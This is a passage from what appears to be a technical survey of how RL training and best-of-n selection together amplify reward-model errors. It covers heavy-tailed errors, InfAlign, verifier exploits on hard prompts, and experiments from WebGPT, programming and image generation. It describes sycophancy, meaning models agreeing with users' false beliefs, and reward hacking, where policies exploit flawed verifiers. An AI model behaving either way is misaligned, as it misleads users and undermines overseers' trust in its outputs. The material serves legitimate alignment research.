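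In the normal example, g(s) = s/2, which always rises with s. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an even simpler example of a harmless error, in which adding a constant to every score creates a gap but leaves the ranking perfect. A fall in quality requires a range of scores in which higher-scoring answers are worse on average. Training on the same reward moves the policy towards that range, and selection may then reach it at an n that would have been harmless on the reference policy.

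This argument relies on the idealised form of training. A real training run can change the mix of answers within a score level, for example by teaching the policy one style of high-scoring answer. In that case, the reference policy's g(s) no longer applies exactly.

### Errors that turn the gain into a loss

Heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, can make g turn down. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if such errors are independent of true value, and very large true values are sufficiently rarer than very large errors, then the average true value of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. An extreme score then almost always comes from an ordinary answer with an extreme error. Stacking would push scores further into this range and could lose everything that milder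 optimisation had gained, although in the limit the result is no worse than the reference policy.

A KL penalty gives little protection here. The same paper shows that with a heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, by producing a tiny share of answers with extremely high scores. However, the reward models it tested had light tails, so errors that depend on answer quality may be the more common cause of decline.

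*Catastrophic Goodhart* also gives an example of such dependence. True value V is standard normal. The error is zero for answers with V below −1 or above 1, and normal with standard deviation 2 for those in between. The error averages zero at every true value, so the reward model looks unbiased. But a score of 4 is far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large positive error than from an answer that is truly that good. By direct calculation, the average true value is about 0.87 for answers with a score of 2, but only about 0.29 for those with a score of 4. The paper gives the limit of this average at extreme scores as 0. It should be 1, because true values at those scores concentrate near the upper end of the noisy range, but the paper's point that true value stops growing still holds.

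The position of the errors in the ranking matters more than their number. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse reward models that put answers in the wrong order without changing the overall distribution of scores. Let q(u) be the true quantile of the answer that the reward model places at quantile u. Training on the proxy quantile with penalty weight β gives a true win rate against the reference policy of

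∫ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The KL divergence depends only on β, whatever the errors are. The weight exp(u/β) grows with u, so mistakes near the top count most. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the top answers, the win rate looked acceptable at low KL and collapsed as KL grew. When the model ranked the top 10% correctly and misjudged everything else, the win rate quickly approached the best possible curve at moderate KL.

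The same method works for stacking if the weight is k·uᵏ⁻¹, with k = 16 for one stage and k = 256 for both. The table shows the results for four invented reward models, again assuming that training exactly reproduces best-of-16. Each figure is the average true quantile of the answer users receive.

| Error in the reward model's ranking | Reference | Either stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
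| None | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Top hundredth are really the worst answers | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Reversing the bottom half does no visible harm, because neither stage ever returns those answers. Reversing the top tenth produces a mild reversal of two percentage points, since even the worst answer in that group is better than nine in ten. The harm is severe in the last row, where one stage alone returns an answer from the bad hundredth about 15% of the time and both together do so about 92% of the time. This reward model would still order about 98% of random pairs of the reference policy's answers correctly, so a developer who tested it on ordinary pairs would think it excellent, and would find each stage helpful when trying it alone.

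Training experiments support the emphasis on the top of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model checks. They refined the rubrics by asking a language model what distinguished two strong answers. Taking the two answers from a better model instead of a good one raised the policy's win rate against a stronger model from 22.4% to 26.5% on health questions and from 39.1% to 42.2% on finance questions. Using four pairs of great and varied answers raised the health figure to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers, so the gains show better agreement with one model's preferences, not necessarily with people's. The comparison also did not include selection after training.

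### When both stages amplify the same behaviour

The analysis so far treats quality as a single number, but developers often worry about a particular bad behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. A sycophantic answer confirms this, and a corrective one explains that muscle cannot turn into fat.

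Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For KL-regularised training, Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the average of A = Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z

and for best-of-n that

change in the average of A = n · Cov( A, uⁿ⁻¹ )

where both covariances are over the reference policy's answers, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over those answers. In words, each stage increases sycophancy if agreeing answers carry more than their share of the weight that the stage gives to high scores. The best-of-n formula is the covariance with the selection factor n·uⁿ⁻¹, whose average is 1. It describes real selection exactly as long as scores don't tie, whereas the training formula assumes that training finds the exact optimum.

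When optimisation is weak, the training condition holds if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrective ones, which is easy to measure. Under stronger optimisation, rare high scores dominate and can reverse the direction of the effect. The conditions for training and selection are parallel, but they can give different results for the same reward model because they weight those scores differently.

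Predicting the effect of stacking requires applying the best-of-n formula again, with the trained policy in place of the reference policy. The covariance and the quantile u are then computed over the trained policy's answers. For a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreement, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average weights of agreeing and corrective answers, where p is the share of agreeing answers. Selection has little to amplify when the behaviour is very rare, but much more once training makes it common enough to appear in most batches of samples.

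Measuring sycophancy after training but before selection can be misleading. The following example adapts a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues' appendix, with the roles swapped and numbers invented for illustration. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with the user. Corrective answers always score 1, while agreeing answers score 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. Training with β = 2 lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 45%, but raises the share of all answers that agree and score 3 from 5% to 15%. Best-of-16 then returns an agreeing answer about 93% of the time, compared with 56% when selection is applied to the reference policy. The developer would have measured a small improvement from training and then deployed a far more sycophantic system than selection alone would have produced.

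Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers and scored them with open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones. The two groups of answers came from different instructions to the model, so part of the difference in scores may reflect a preference for a warmer or more confident style rather than for agreement itself.

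Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N to a supervised model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Selection with the same reward model can therefore help on one question and harm on another, and an average over all prompts may hide both effects. Training the same supervised model with PPO also made it more sycophantic. They never applied best-of-N to the PPO-trained model, so they measured each stage separately, but not the combined effect.

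As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers during training. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above the reference policy's level, and prove that, of all policies that meet this condition, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would give. The penalty's size depends on exp(r/β), the weight used in training. Selection instead weights answers by a power of their quantile, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a later best-of-n step, even if that step uses the corrected reward. If selection uses the original reward, the preference for agreement returns in full on the prompts where that reward favours agreement.

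## How training for best-of-n changes what the policy learns

The training methods described so far optimise a single sampled answer, which is the wrong objective if the developer will return the best of 16. A policy that produces one excellent answer and fifteen poor ones is nearly useless when users see its first answer, but very good under best-of-16. An inference-aware objective therefore scores the policy on the answer that best-of-n selects. This changes which answers training makes more likely, and so which of the reward model's errors it reinforces.

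### A reward for winning after selection

InfAlign, the framework of Balashankar and colleagues, starts from the inference-time win rate. Take the best of n answers from the trained policy and the best of n from the reference policy, both chosen by proxy reward. The inference-time win rate W is the probability that the trained policy's winner scores higher, counting ties as half. The objective for each prompt is

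W(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Balashankar and colleagues prove that ordinary KL-regularised training can reach the best policy for any deployment procedure, as long as the developer transforms the reward first. The proof takes one step. Let π* be the policy that maximises the objective, and define a new reward

R(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The exact solution of KL-regularised training multiplies the reference policy π_ref by exp(R/β), which gives π*. So a suitable reward exists, but this definition doesn't help find it, because it already contains π*. A second, more useful theorem identifies an answer's transformed reward as the rate, measured at the optimum, at which W rises as the policy becomes more likely to produce that answer.

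For best-of-n, this rate depends only on the answer's reward quantile u. Let F(u) be the probability that one sample from the trained policy has a quantile of at most u. The trained policy's winner is at or below u with probability F(u)ⁿ, and the reference policy's winner has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

W = 1 − n ∫ F(u)ⁿ · uⁿ⁻¹ du

with the integral running from 0 to 1, and the transformed reward Φ(u) has the slope

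Φ′(u) = n² · F(u)ⁿ⁻¹ · uⁿ⁻¹

With n = 1, the reward equals the answer's quantile, so its slope is constant. With larger n, the slope is tiny except near the top quantiles. Improving an answer from the 30th to the 40th percentile adds almost nothing to the reward, because another sample would be chosen anyway.

F describes the policy that training has yet to find, so the formula can't be used directly. Balashankar and colleagues alternate between updating Φ and updating F until the two agree. They also prove that, if scores never tie, W and the KL divergence depend only on the transformation, β and n, not on the language model or reward model, so they can compare transformations by numerical integration without training any models.

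### Why exp(10u) suits best-of-4

For training, Balashankar and colleagues use the simpler transformation exp(tu), where a larger t puts more emphasis on the top of the ranking. In their numerical comparison, exp(10u) was almost as good as the optimal transformation for best-of-4, as was exp(5u) for best-of-2. Both u and log u did worse, although they are optimal or nearly optimal without selection.

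A rough calculation shows why t = 10 fits. Suppose training has made the policy similar to best-of-2, so that F(u) = u². With n = 4, the slope is then 16u⁹, and Φ rises in proportion to u¹⁰. The constant factor makes no difference, since the developer can adjust β to match. At u = 0.9, Φ has reached 35% of its maximum and exp(10u) has reached 37%. At u = 0.5, both are below 1%. Under both functions, the top tenth of the ranking accounts for nearly two thirds of the available reward, whereas log u mostly rewards avoiding bad answers.

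The training procedure has three steps:

1. **Calibration.** Before training, draw K = 100 answers per prompt from the reference policy and score them. The estimated quantile of a new answer is the share of these 100 that it outscores.
2. **Transformation.** Replace the estimated quantile u with exp(tu).
3. **Reinforcement learning.** Run PPO on the transformed reward with the usual KL penalty.

Balashankar and colleagues estimate that calibration takes about 29% of the total training time.

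The quantile estimates are coarse, and the transformation is steepest near the top quantiles, where errors matter most. With K = 100 samples, the paper's error bound implies a 95% probability that the estimates for all answers to a prompt are within about 0.14 of their true quantiles. An answer at the true quantile 0.99 beats all 100 samples about 37% of the time, and then receives the same reward as the best possible answer.

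This ceiling also offers some protection, because an exploit with an enormous raw score gets no more reward than any other answer that beats all 100 samples.

### Measured gains in win rate

Balashankar and colleagues used versions of PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, for both the policy and the reward model. The larger PaLM-2 M, trained on the same preference datasets, stood in for the true reward. They trained policies for helpful dialogue and for summarising Reddit posts, using several penalty weights, and plotted each method's win rate against KL divergence. The competing methods included PPO on the raw reward and two methods that train a policy to imitate best-of-n.

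With best-of-4 selection, exp(10u) had win rates up to 3% higher than the best competing method on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. The gains were larger with best-of-32. On helpfulness, both exp(5u) and exp(10u) beat the competing methods at n = 2, 4 and 32, so a developer doesn't need to match the t in exp(tu) exactly to n.

Training for best-of-n helped on these tasks at the tested penalty weights, according to the larger judge. It could still do harm with a reward model that makes more mistakes among the responses it ranks highest, and using KL divergence for the comparison hides part of that risk.

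### The KL penalty acts before selection

The penalty in the objective measures how far the distribution of the policy's single samples has moved from the reference policy. It does not restrain the distribution of answers users receive after selection, which can move much further.

Balashankar and colleagues chose this placement because, they argue, the penalty preserves abilities the model gained from supervised fine-tuning, and the model must remain suitable for other tasks, where developers may use it differently. For a simplified class of models, they prove that KL-regularised training has the same solution as optimising the reward and the supervised objective together. They note that moving the penalty to the deployed distribution would reduce the problem to standard alignment. For best-of-n, a developer could use standard methods to find the best deployed distribution of quantiles,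 G(u), and then train the policy towards G(u)^(1/n), which best-of-n would turn back into G(u).

Penalising the KL of the policy itself makes sense for preserving general abilities. But overoptimisation depends on the answers users receive, and policies with the same KL can produce very different distributions of answers after best-of-n selection.

The table below illustrates this for best-of-4, using the formulas above and exact solutions for each training reward. The last column gives the average true quantile of the deployed answer under the faulty reward model from the previous section, which ranks every answer correctly except its top 1%, which are really the worst. The raw-reward row assumes that scores under the reference policy are normally distributed.

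| Training reward | Policy KL (nats) | Deployed KL (nats) | Proxy win rate | Deployed answers from the top hundredth | True quantile with faulty top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 50% | 4% | 0.77 |
| log u | 0.64 | 1.8 | 80% | 15% | 0.80 |
| u | 0.64 | 2.0 | 83% | 18% | 0.78 |
| Raw reward | 0.64 | 2.4 | 87% | 39% | 0.58 |
| exp(10u) | 0.64 | 2.6 | 90% | 41% | 0.57 |
| exp(10u), stronger penalty | 0.26 | 1.8 | 80% | 24% | 0.70 |

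At a policy KL of 0.64 nats, training on exp(10u) gives the highest proxy win rate, as its designers intended. It moves the deployed distribution further and draws far more answers from the very top of the ranking, which benefits users if those answers are reliable. With the faulty reward model, training on exp(10u) lowers the average true quantile from 0.77 under best-of-4 alone to 0.57, while training on log u still raises it slightly. Single samples from the exp(10u) policy would average about 0.63, so combining this training with best-of-4 selection gives a worse result than either alone.

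In the last row, the policy trained on exp(10u) reaches the 80% win rate with a KL of 0.26 nats, compared with 0.64 for log u. Most of this saving comes from measuring KL before selection. After selection, the two deployed distributions are about equally far from the reference policy, and exp(10u) still takes more answers from the top hundredth.

The raw-reward row complicates the case against InfAlign because, with normally distributed scores, ordinary training on the raw reward concentrates on the highest-scoring answers almost as much as training on exp(10u) does. Inference-aware training therefore looks much riskier than training on ranks but only slightly riskier than standard RLHF, and it can be safer against rare, extreme exploits. In the row for exp(10u) at 0.64 nats, training multiplies the probability of any answer by at most about 15, and best-of-4 by at most another factor of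 4. A one-in-a-million exploit would therefore reach users at most about 60 times in a million, whereas training on the raw reward has no such cap.

### Selecting with the verifier, learning from the true reward

InfAlign uses one reward model for both selection and training. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) separates the two roles. During training, a learned verifier r picks the best of n answers, and the policy is trained to maximise the average true reward R(x,y) of the answers r picks. This suits mathematics, where developers know the correct answers to the training problems but not to users' questions.

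The objective penalises the policy for wrong answers that the verifier selects. Suppose r selects a fluent but wrong solution. Its true reward is 0, which is below the average for selected answers, so the gradient lowers its probability. The gradient also raises the probability of answers that r would have scored higher, because they would have displaced the wrong one. If the selected solution is correct, the gradient instead raises its probability and lowers that of answers that could have displaced it. The policy therefore learns to produce correct answers that the verifier will also select.

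Chow and colleagues tested this on the MATH benchmark with Gemma 2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter language model. For the untrained policy, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 60.0% of problems (pass@32), but the answer the verifier chose was correct on only 26.8%. On about a third of all problems, then, the verifier chose a wrong answer although a correct one was among the samples. At higher sampling temperatures, which make the answers more varied, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell as n grew.

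Training the policy with the verifier selecting answers and the true reward providing the learning signal raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. Single-sample accuracy rose from about 22% to 26%, so selection added roughly five points both before and after training. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better individual answers rather than better use of selection. However, the trained policy kept its accuracy better at high temperatures, which Chow and colleagues take as a sign that it had adapted to the verifier's mistakes.

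Two comparisons help explain the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the verifier's score as the reward performed poorly. Chow and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, citing earlier work, but they do not measure how often the policy exploited the verifier's errors. They also trained policies using the true reward both to select a response and to score it. These policies improved on the untrained one under best-of-32 with the learned verifier, but by much less. Training with a perfect selector never exposes a policy to the verifier's mistakes, so the policy cannot learn to avoid them. These policies did learn to cover more possible solutions, and one version raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%.

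Balashankar and colleagues argue that Chow and colleagues' objective has no KL term, so its optimal solution is degenerate and may destroy the model's other abilities. The formal objective does lack one, but the implementation adds a KL penalty relative to a moving average of the policy itself. Because that average moves with the policy, the penalty slows changes between updates but doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the original reference policy.

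For open-ended tasks such as writing or giving advice, developers rarely have a true reward for assigning credit. The proxy reward must then both select among the n samples and assign credit, so the protection against verifier errors disappears.

### How much each sample counts

These objectives change how much weight each sample receives during training. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) derives these weights for several deployment procedures. It treats each procedure as a function that maps the policy's probability of an answer to the probability that the procedure returns it. The sample's weight is the derivative of this function, which multiplies the usual reward in the policy gradient.

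For best-of-N, let P be the probability that a single sample from the current policy scores lower than answer y, and let p be the probability of y. Selection returns y when all N samples score no higher than y and at least one of them is y:

P(return y) = (P + p)ᴺ − Pᴺ

Now make y slightly more likely at the expense of worse answers. P + p stays fixed while P falls, so the derivative is

N · Pᴺ⁻¹

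This is the factor by which best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability, with the quantile measured under the current policy. The training step therefore favours the same samples that selection will favour at deployment. With N = 16, the median answer has a weight of about 0.0005, and the best answer has a weight close to 16. (Methods that train on the highest reward among k samples, known as max@k, have a similar aim.)

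Ousherovitch and Tewari simplify the gradient by ignoring the effect of making other answers more likely. In a test on protein sequences, this shortcut overestimated the gradient by about 26% on average, so they advise a lower learning rate. They also warn of "winner-take-all" instability, in which training relies mainly on the top 1/N of samples and the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to N. A few highly rated answers therefore have a great deal of influence, and some of them may exploit reward errors.

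When the reward is pass or fail, the weight of a passing answer becomes N(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, where p is now the probability that one sample passes. This weight is close to N on prompts the policy almost never passes and close to zero on prompts it often passes. Chow and colleagues derive an equivalent gradient for this case, written in terms of the selected answers.

### An imperfect pass/fail verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts some wrong answers. On a given prompt, the policy produces genuine passes with probability g and exploits with probability h. Both receive a pass, so the best-of-16 objective gives them the same weight:

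16 · (1 − g − h)¹⁵

In an invented example, h = 0.01 on two prompts, an easy one with g = 0.5 and a hard one with g = 0.005. The weight is about 0.0004 on the easy prompt and about 12.8 on the hard one, roughly 35,000 times as large. The objective therefore places nearly all its weight on the hard prompt, where two thirds of passing answers are exploits, compared with 2% on the easy prompt.

Ordinary training on the pass rate gives every passing sample a weight of 1. With equal numbers of these two kinds of prompt, about 4% of the weight on passing answers would go to exploits. Under the best-of-16 objective, the share is about 67%. To stabilise training, Ousherovitch and Tewari multiply the weight by p/(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ), which reduces it on hard prompts. In this example, that makes the imbalance smaller but still leaves the hard prompt with a weight of about 0.9 and the other with about 0.0002.

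The outcome changes if the true reward assigns the credit, as in Chow and colleagues' method. Assume that selection picks at random among the passing answers. The probability of returning a genuine solution is then

g/(g + h) · (1 − (1 − g − h)¹⁶)

Differentiating with respect to g and h gives the weight of each kind of answer.

| Answer | Weight with verifier credit | Weight with true-reward credit |
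|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, genuine pass | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Easy prompt, exploit | 0.0004 | −1.9 |
| Hard prompt, genuine pass | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| Hard prompt, exploit | 12.8 | −0.5 |

When the true reward assigns credit, exploits have negative weights, so training makes them less likely. This effect is strongest on the easy prompt, where an exploit usually replaces a genuine solution. The problem in the example therefore comes from letting the flawed verifier assign credit, and optimising for best-of-n magnifies it by shifting training towards hard prompts.

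Reinforcing exploits on hard prompts need not leave users worse off. Suppose training with verifier credit makes genuine solutions and exploits each ten times as common on the hard prompt. Best-of-16 then returns a genuine solution 31% of the time instead of 7%, and an exploit 62% instead of 14%. If an exploit is no worse than an ordinary failure, users gain overall, even though the verifier has become much less trustworthy.

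A reversal is possible if the policy carries the exploit over to prompts it could already solve. Suppose g falls to 0.3 and h rises to 0.4 on the easy prompt. Nearly every batch of 16 still contains a passing answer, but selection now returns an exploit 57% of the time, up from 2%. Such a transfer is plausible because language models share their parameters across prompts, but experiments are needed to determine how often it happens.

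### Variety helps good and bad answers alike

The same weights can also limit overoptimisation. Once at least one of the n samples for a prompt is likely to pass, an objective built for best-of-n gives that prompt almost no weight. Ousherovitch and Tewari give the example of a model that answers correctly half the time. Raising this to 90% makes practically no difference when the model has 100 attempts, but ordinary training still tries to raise it. An inference-aware objective would barely change the policy on such prompts, so the policy would drift less and have fewer opportunities to learn an exploit there.

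Training for best-of-n also helps to preserve variety in the policy's answers. Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B on correct answers to MATH problems. Optimising for 64 attempts lowered single-sample accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%, but raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 59.8% to 67.6%. With reinforcement learning, training for 16 attempts raised the share solved within 32 attempts from 35.8% to 40.0%. Chow and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 61.6% to 59.8%, while their best inference-aware method increased it to 67.1%.

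These experiments measured success by correct answers or program tests, so extra variety could only help selection. Its effect is less clear with a flawed reward model. A lack of variety happens to limit the damage that selection can do, and an objective that preserves variety removes this limit. Selection can then find more good answers that the policy would otherwise have stopped producing, but also more exploits.

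Training for best-of-n can lead a policy to high-reward outputs that ordinary reinforcement learning misses. In the first of Ousherovitch and Tewari's protein experiments, the reward depended on how strongly a generated protein repels water. It had a modest peak at low values, a heavy penalty in the middle and a narrow, much higher peak at high values. Ordinary reinforcement learning settled on the modest peak, with an average reward of 3.2 for a single sample. Training for best-of-8 got past the penalised region and raised the single-sample average to 9.8.

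In the second experiment, the model had to generate a protein with the opposite water-repelling property to a given one. With a single sample, the policies trained for best-of-n scored 5.4 to 5.8, compared with 7.3 after ordinary training. With four samples, they scored higher than the ordinarily trained policy, at 8.8 to 9.1 against 8.0. Their outputs also covered a wider range of values, while those from ordinary training clustered around a safe average.

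The reward in both experiments was exactly what Ousherovitch and Tewari wanted to maximise, so the narrow peak was a real success. A learned reward model can have narrow peaks that are mistakes, and these can't be distinguished from real successes during training by the model's score alone.

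## What experiments on trained and then selected policies show

A developer who already picks the best of several samples needs to know what training adds to the answer users receive. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI tested this early on with human judges in *WebGPT* (2021). They trained GPT-3 models to answer open-ended questions by searching the web and quoting what they found.

### Little gain from training before selection

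Nakano and colleagues first trained the WebGPT policies to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 comparisons between answers. They used the reward model to train policies with PPO and a KL penalty, and also to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. When they combined the two methods, they used the same reward model for both.

With the 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred the best of 64 imitation answers to a single imitation answer 68% of the time, and preferred a single answer from the reinforcement learning policy to a single imitation answer 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n brought little benefit over best-of-n alone, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its main evaluations. People preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted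 Reddit answers 69% of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 68% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.75, and a 58% preference to about 0.32. If the two gains had added up, people would have preferred the stacked policy to plain imitation about 75% of the time, and to best-of-64 alone about 58% of the time. Instead, nearly all of the gain from training disappeared when selection was added.

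But selection still helped the trained policy. If the stacked policy was about as good as best-of-64 alone, people would have preferred its answers to the trained policy's single answers about 61% of the time. The WebGPT results therefore show no sign that selection makes a trained policy worse. The gap between proxy and true reward may have widened, but checking this would require the reward model's scores for the same answers.

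Nakano and colleagues offer two possible reasons why combining reinforcement learning with selection gave disappointing results. Both stages optimised the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimise, especially with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lowers the policy's entropy, so the answers available for selection vary less.

Two other details make the first reason plausible. The reward model's comparisons came mainly from imitation and best-of-n policies, so it had less training on the kinds of answers that reinforcement learning produces. The team also trained a second reward model on separate data, as a cheap substitute for human judges. It predicted human preferences well, but the team vouches for it only on policies that had not been optimised with reinforcement learning. Neither detail shows how much of the shortfall came from reward errors.

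### Lost variety or exploited errors

The two reasons have different remedies. If training has made the samples too similar, the developer needs a more varied policy. If the samples still differ but the reward model selects ones it scores too highly, the developer needs a better way to choose among them. Developers can tell these cases apart by measuring the samples, but not from human preferences for the final answers.

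| Measurement on the trained policy's samples | Lost variety | Exploited errors |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's proxy reward minus the average sample's | Small | Can be large |
| True quality of the best sample | Lower than before training | Can remain high |
| Effect of selecting by true quality instead | Little improvement | Large improvement |

Loss of variety and reward exploitation are hard to distinguish when training has spread an exploit to nearly every sample, because the policy lost its variety by exploiting the reward. Even a perfect selector would then find few good answers. Tracking how often the exploit occurs during training would reveal this.

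A third possibility is that every sample ties at the maximum score. Best-of-n then picks at random, even when the samples differ greatly in true quality. Such ties are common with pass/fail verifiers.

### Programming problems that training puts out of reach

Programming tasks let researchers study the effect of lost variety on its own, because developers can use tests instead of a reward model to choose among solutions. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 2,490 problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

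On 276 held-out problems from the same collection, CodeContests, training raised the share solved with one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7% but lowered the share solved within 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%, a loss of about seven problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, one-attempt success rose from 21.1% to 26.8% and 128-attempt success fell from 51.0% to 49.3%. The trained model's answers also had much lower entropy.

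In this experiment, the tests served as training reward, selection reward and final measure, so a solution that passed could not count as a selection mistake, even if the tests missed a bug. The fall at 128 attempts is therefore evidence of lost variety, but it cannot show whether errors in the tests were exploited. The fall is also small, and a developer who could run only a few attempts would still benefit from training.

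When Bagirov and colleagues rewarded only solutions that passed every test, training failed more broadly, and success on CodeContests dropped to 9.2% with one attempt and 22.7% with 128 attempts. A loss of variety alone can't explain this, because it would not lower the success rate of a single attempt.

### What max@k training recovers

To counter the loss, Bagirov and colleagues trained the policy to maximise max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. The policy draws more than k samples, and each sample receives credit from every subset of size k that contains it, equal to the highest reward in that subset.

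Suppose four samples have rewards 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and k = 2. Each sample belongs to three of the six possible pairs. Adding up the highest reward in each of a sample's three pairs gives the following credits, before GRPO rescales them.

| Sample's reward | Highest rewards in its three pairs | Credit (sum ÷ 6) | Credit minus average | Ordinary reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.28 | −0.07 | −0.43 |
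| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.28 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.33 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | +0.15 | +0.58 |

Ordinary training reinforces the answer that scores 0.5 because its score is above average. Max@k training slightly discourages that answer because the best answer's large credit raises the average credit just above the 0.5 answer's credit. The two worst answers get equal credit because neither has the higher reward when paired with a better answer.

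Walder and Karkhanis had already derived this credit rule for samples from the current policy, but many training algorithms save computation by reusing samples from a slightly older one. Bagirov and colleagues extended the rule to these older samples by correcting for the change in each sample's probability. The exact correction multiplies probability ratios across each subset, which requires too much computation, so they used an approximation that is accurate when the two policies are close.

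The table gives the average share of tests passed, either by one sample or by the best of 128. Both reinforcement learning methods reused samples for three updates.

| Training | CodeContests, one sample | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one sample | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary, one pass over the data | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
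| Max@k, one pass | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |
| Ordinary, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |

On CodeContests, max@k training more than recovered the loss at 128 samples, but scored about three points lower than ordinary training on single-sample performance. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary training did better than one pass of max@k training on both measures. So longer training does not always reduce variety, and part of the apparent benefit of max@k may depend on how long each method trains.

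The gain was larger on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, where the best-of-128 score rose from 0.619 to 0.710. The next-best method designed for best-of-n reached 0.673. Some other methods of this kind did worse than no training. One of these, which Bagirov and colleagues attribute to Chow and colleagues, credits only the best sample in each group. It scored 0.702 on CodeContests and 0.609 on MBPP. How an algorithm estimates the gradient can therefore matter as much as whether it optimises for best-of-n.

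### Images chosen by a different scorer

Training and selection combined much better in an experiment with images, where the two stages used different scorers. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, with a version other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The training reward came from GenEval, a program that detects objects in an image and checks their number, colour and position. For selection, Bhatnagar asked a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, whether each image matched the prompt.

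Another vision-language model and another object detector evaluated the results, and an image counted as correct only if it passed both. The success rates over 398 new prompts were as follows.

| Policy | One image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 77.8% |

Selection removed about 30% of the failures both before and after training. Training added 27 percentage points without selection and 19 with it, whereas in WebGPT it added almost nothing. The judges used neither the training reward nor the selection model directly, so this is reasonable evidence that combining training with selection can improve true quality.

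Training did not obviously narrow the range of prompts the model could handle. With a perfect selector, the trained model's lead over the original shrank from 27 points with one image to 12 with 32 images, but the original never overtook it. Given up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the original did not, and the original solved three that the trained model did not. Many of the 20 specified an object's position. In the programming experiment, by contrast, the untrained model solved more problems than the trained one when both had many attempts.

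Human ratings give reason for caution about the exact figures. Bhatnagar recruited three people who did not know which model had produced each image. They judged 70.4% of the original model's best-of-16 images correct, compared with 75.9% of the trained model's single images. On the same images, selection scored 10.8 points below training with the detector judge, about twice the gap in the human ratings, and half a point above training with the vision-language judge.

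Each automatic judge was biased towards images from a process that had used a scorer of its own kind. The detector judge accepted 89.7% of the trained model's correct images, compared with 78.9% of the correct images chosen from the original model. The vision-language judge accepted 34.7% of the wrong images chosen by the other vision-language model, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. A selected wrong image has already scored highly with one vision-language model, so another is more likely to accept it than a random wrong image.

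A stacked policy may benefit from the biases of both the detector used in its training and the vision-language model that chose the final image. The human raters did not assess the stacked images, so the 77.8% success rate could be too high.

The main results also leave out the most direct test of shared errors, which is to select among the trained model's images using its training reward. Bhatnagar tried the GenEval reward as a selector for the original model, on the 258 prompts whose objects it can recognise. The best of 16 was correct 43.2% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the vision-language selector and 67.0% for a perfect selector. The same comparison for the trained model would show whether the reward had become an even worse selector after training. Without it, the good result could come from using a different scorer or from the trained model still producing varied images.

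### How exploits accumulate before selection

Reward errors affect selection more if training has already made exploits common in the samples. Three research teams measured this increase in exploits in 2026, but their experiments did not include the selection step.

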